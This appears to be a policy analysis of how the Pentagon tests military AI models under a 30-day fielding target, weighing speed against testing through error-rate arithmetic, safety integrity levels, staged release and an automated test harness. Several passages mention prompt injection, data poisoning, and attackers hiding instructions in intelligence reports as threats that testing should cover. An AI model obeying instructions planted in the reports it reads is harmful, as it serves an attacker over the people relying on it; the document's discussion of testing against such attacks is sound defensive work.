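| Their value appears late | A model can pass on familiar conditions and fail in the next season | Officials who report monthly give this less weight |
| Few of them rest on statute | Most come from departmental rules or optional guidance | The board or a programme uses this freedom |
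| A demonstration does not show them | A fragile detector looks as good as a robust one until the enemy puts up nets | Officials accept a demonstration as proof |

The first half of the argument is well supported, but it shows only that the conditions for weaker testing exist. The second half, about how officials behave, is plausible because an official who drops a winter test in March immediately improves that month's speed report, and somebody else may be in charge if the detector fails the following January. A direct check would compare the test plans of similar systems from before and after January 2026 and count the trials against nets, in new terrain and after retraining.

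Tests for attack may survive pressure to deploy quickly better than tests for drift and upkeep. Security offices have their own reasons to demand attack tests, section 1513 covers at least poisoning, and software can try thousands of prompt injections overnight. Tests for drift and upkeep have less support of this kind and are harder to speed up. Testing a model on new winter data means waiting for winter, and the simplest way to learn how long a correction takes is to wait until the model needs one.

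### A model in service before its test results

In a hypothetical case under the 30-day target, a company releases a language model on day 0, the Pentagon puts it into service on day 30, testers finish the full set of tests on day 60, and a new version replaces it on day 120. The model is in service for 90 days, and nobody has the full test results for the first 30 days, a third of that time.

| Schedule | In service from | Full results | Replaced | Service before full results |
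|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field on day 30 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 120 | 33% |
| Field on day 30, with faster replacement | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 50% |
| Wait for the results | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 150 | 0% |

Testers will know something by day 30, halfway through testing. But if they find a serious fault on day 60 and the vendor needs 30 days to fix it, users will have the faulty model until day 90 unless they can return to the old version.

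Waiting for the results also has a cost, because users always work with a model that is 30 days older. Suppose the old version gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong. A good update lowers this to 8, a bad one raises it to 40, and only the full test reveals which kind it is. If p is the share of updates that are bad, fielding each update at once leads to this many errors per 100 answers during those 30 days:

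8 × (1 − p) + 40 × p = 8 + 32p

Waiting leads to 10 errors, so the two choices are equal when p is 2/32, or about 6 per cent. Fielding at once leads to 9.6 errors if one update in 20 is bad, which is slightly better than waiting, and 11.2 if one in ten is bad, which is worse. Advocates of speed and their critics could thus both be right about different systems. A programme needs to know how often its updates are bad to tell which case applies, and it learns this mainly by testing them.

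The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but mistakenly putting a school on a target list may do far more harm than writing a clumsy summary. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably field a writing assistant on day 30 and a targeting tool later.

### The case for speed

Soldiers can die because a good update arrives late. Suppose a base's software spots 80 of every 100 attack drones and a new version would spot 90. If 200 drones attack in a month, the base would miss about 20 more during a 30-day delay. An inquiry into a bad update can identify its victims, but investigators seldom count the people an earlier update would have saved, so a department that fears blame may test for too long.

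The older process was often slow. A security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, so a model updated every three months would be four to six versions behind by the time it was authorized. Complaints about such delays predate Hegseth. In January 2024, the Defense Innovation Board (2024), a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation.

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert give examples of faster delivery. In 2024 the Navy updated the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea. Under the drone programme Replicator, the Pentagon went from a concept to a contract for prototypes in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. These examples are evidence that the Pentagon can deliver faster, but not of how well the results work.

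Frequent updates also help against drift and enemies who adapt, as Russian forces in Ukraine do by changing their camouflage. In his memo, Hegseth calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Six months of careful testing does little to help a drone crew if the enemy changes its camouflage nets every two weeks.

New versions may also resist attacks better, as Opus 5 did with prompt injections, so an army that delays an update may keep the more vulnerable model. But GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor, so each new version still needs testing, despite the memo's claim that models become "smarter and more robust every day."

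Use in the field can reveal faults that no test range would, because the enemy is real and thousands of users try things that testers did not think of. This works best for faults that users notice, such as a program crash or a planned route that crosses a lake, and badly for a vehicle that the detector missed or a report that an agent left out of its summary. Early fielding is therefore an especially poor substitute for attack tests, since a successful attack often leaves the user with nothing to report.

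Officials also deny that they want less testing. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment, said in December 2025 that the Pentagon was "reducing bloated oversight and increasing the number of actual testers and test capacity", according to Breaking Defense (2025). That would be a sensible exchange, because a second winter trial finds more faults than a second official reading the test report. The cuts to the operational test office are evidence that the Pentagon is reducing oversight, but a rise in the number of testers and trials at the services' test agencies would be evidence that it is carrying out the rest of the plan.

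### How much risk a deadline accepts

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, object that the supposed race with China leads the United States to accept more risk than it otherwise would. They distinguish risk tolerance, the risk a society is willing to bear, from a risk threshold, the measured level above which somebody has to act. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later developed risk analysis methods for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West conclude that an arms race did not prevent the country from setting strict limits then and need not do so now.

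They illustrate such thresholds with safety integrity levels, which classify safety systems by how often they may fail when needed. The last two columns below apply the earlier rule that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Failures when needed | Clean trials to support the upper limit | Trials per day in a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
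| 1 | 1 to 10% | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1% | 300 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 |

A team that can run ten independent trials a day could support level 2 within 30 days, but level 3 would take 300 days. If the department sets the deadline but not the level, the accepted risk depends on how many trials the team can run in a month. The January strategy sets a number of days but no acceptable failure rate, which is a stronger objection to it than the general complaint about an arms race.

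Khlaaf and West also reject general benchmarks as a substitute for military tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and there is no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is little evidence of whether it can select targets. They also criticise AI companies' red-teaming, which often means trying to get harmful answers out of a model with no particular use in mind. A military headquarters would learn more from attackers who hide instructions in the kind of intelligence reports it uses.

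The paper's argument has some weaknesses. The paper dates from April 2025, so it cannot show what the January 2026 strategy did. It relies on history and engineering principles and does not compare hurried tests with thorough ones. It also criticises technologists for setting risk thresholds that belong to democratic institutions, but in this case Hegseth, who answers to an elected president, made the choice.

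Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different ways from people. They are right that a detector should not pass merely because it beats a tired analyst on average, since an enemy could exploit its particular weaknesses. But a commander choosing between the software and the analyst still needs to know how their average performance compares.

### Too few testers for too many models

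Kane and Chaudhry, who have no general objection to speed, argue that removing barriers was only half of the work, because a good test also needs people, computers and data, which the board cannot create by waiving rules. Neither hiring nor building new facilities would help quickly. A security clearance takes most of a year, and accrediting the Pentagon's own computing centres takes from six months to more than two years. A team that receives a new model on day 0 therefore has to test it with the staff and computers it already has.

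They add that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of its own. A vendor knows its model best but also wants to sell it, and its tests may not cover the army's tasks. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make up answers, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The questions are not military, and newer models may do better. But the range is so wide that it is hard to judge a new model from a general impression of how good language models are.

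Shortened tests could even slow adoption. Users who do not know where a model fails may stop using it, like the fighter pilot who switched off an AI assistant before it could help. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University similarly argues in Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as AI that works in operations. The effect depends on how users behave, though, and some trust fluent software too much, so a shortened test could lead to either mistake.

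*Governance as a "Blocker"* focuses on the waivers. The new strategy lets officials negotiate away oversight case by case, and the department is losing the experts needed to judge each case. For example, a board member would need to know whether a detector that has passed a test on sand still needs one on snow. The commentary describes this as a risk to the integrity of government procurement, but its abstract does not cite a harmful waiver.

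Kane and Chaudhry think Memorandum 11's plans for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts are sound, but only if Congress pays for them. They say the memorandum does not identify an office responsible for assurance. It does assign the writing of test methods to the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, the latter acting through the director of the National Security Agency, but it is less clear who would run the tests on each new model.

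### Ways to test at speed

Staged release would reduce the harm from a bad update without stopping good ones. Suppose the Pentagon gives a new version to 5 per cent of users on day 30 and, if the test results are good, to everyone on day 60. By day 120, only about 2 per cent of its total use will have come before the results, compared with a third if everyone had received it on day 30. However, the other 95 per cent of users would wait another 30 days.

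If Maven has 100,000 users, the first group would have 5,000 people. If each received ten answers a day, the group would receive 1.5 million in 30 days, and a fault affecting one answer in 1,000 would occur about 1,500 times. Testers would then have a good chance of finding accidental faults if somebody checked a sample. This gives less protection against enemies, who may save their best attack until everyone uses the new version.

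Testers could also start earlier. If they received each model 30 days before its public release, they could finish 60 days of tests 30 days after release, just in time for the Pentagon's target, though the vendor may change the model before releasing it. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June might provide such access, but companies may decline, and it concentrates on the dangers of cyber-capable models, not on how well a model serves a military staff. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that adds audits and outside evaluations, which are also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, which would not reveal whether a model summarises intelligence reports correctly.

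Continuous testing would spread evaluation over a system's whole life. The Defense Department's developmental test office considers comprehensive tests of a fixed version unrealistic for AI and wants independent evidence from several points in development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarks a formal part of Pentagon testing. Officials whom GAO interviewed, however, listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the challenges of buying AI.

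Schmidt and colleagues describe a form of continuous testing in which software checks each change automatically, digital twins run the new version in simulated battles, and an independent office still oversees the results. They would also let evidence from developmental tests count towards operational ones, which saves time but makes it more important that someone other than the developer checks that evidence. Automatic checks are especially suited to catching regressions, because a computer can compare two versions within hours.

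Schmidt and colleagues describe the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter as both an essential achievement and a warning. It lets testers evaluate combat that would be too dangerous or expensive on a real range, but building a version that decision-makers could trust proved very difficult. A simulation of snow or camouflage would similarly need to be checked against real images, and checked again whenever the enemy developed a new camouflage net.

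Michael Peck of Defense News reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software that could do much of this work for language models and agents. They wanted a "harness", a common system into which testers could plug any vendor's model. It would assess new models as they came out, simulate failing networks, run hostile prompts automatically, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Proposals were due by 24 March.

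None of the accounts cited here reports a winner or a finished product. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had no independent way to measure whether Maven had caught up with human analysts, and could not independently evaluate generative AI at the scale it needed. If they are right, the harness was not yet in wide use five months after the deadline.

The comparison of people with and without AI would be the most useful part, and it need not take long. If a test has 300 tasks and one officer working with the model needs 20 minutes for each, the test takes 100 hours, or about a day for ten officers. Testing 32 new versions a year would take 3,200 hours, roughly the work of two full-time staff. But the officers would have to come from the units that use the system, and they are the people a headquarters can least spare during a war.

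As Peck describes it, the harness would cover attacks better than drift or upkeep. Automated hostile prompts would reveal many weaknesses, especially if the software adapts them to each model instead of using a fixed list. Repeated assessments would catch regressions between versions. But a new version can pass the same mission benchmark in June and December while the enemy's methods change in between, so somebody has to keep adding recent cases from the field to the benchmark.

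The monthly speed reports could help with maintenance. The Pentagon's digital and AI office already has to measure how long the pace-setting projects take to deliver an update. It could measure from when a user reports a fault to when a corrected version has passed its tests and reached that user.
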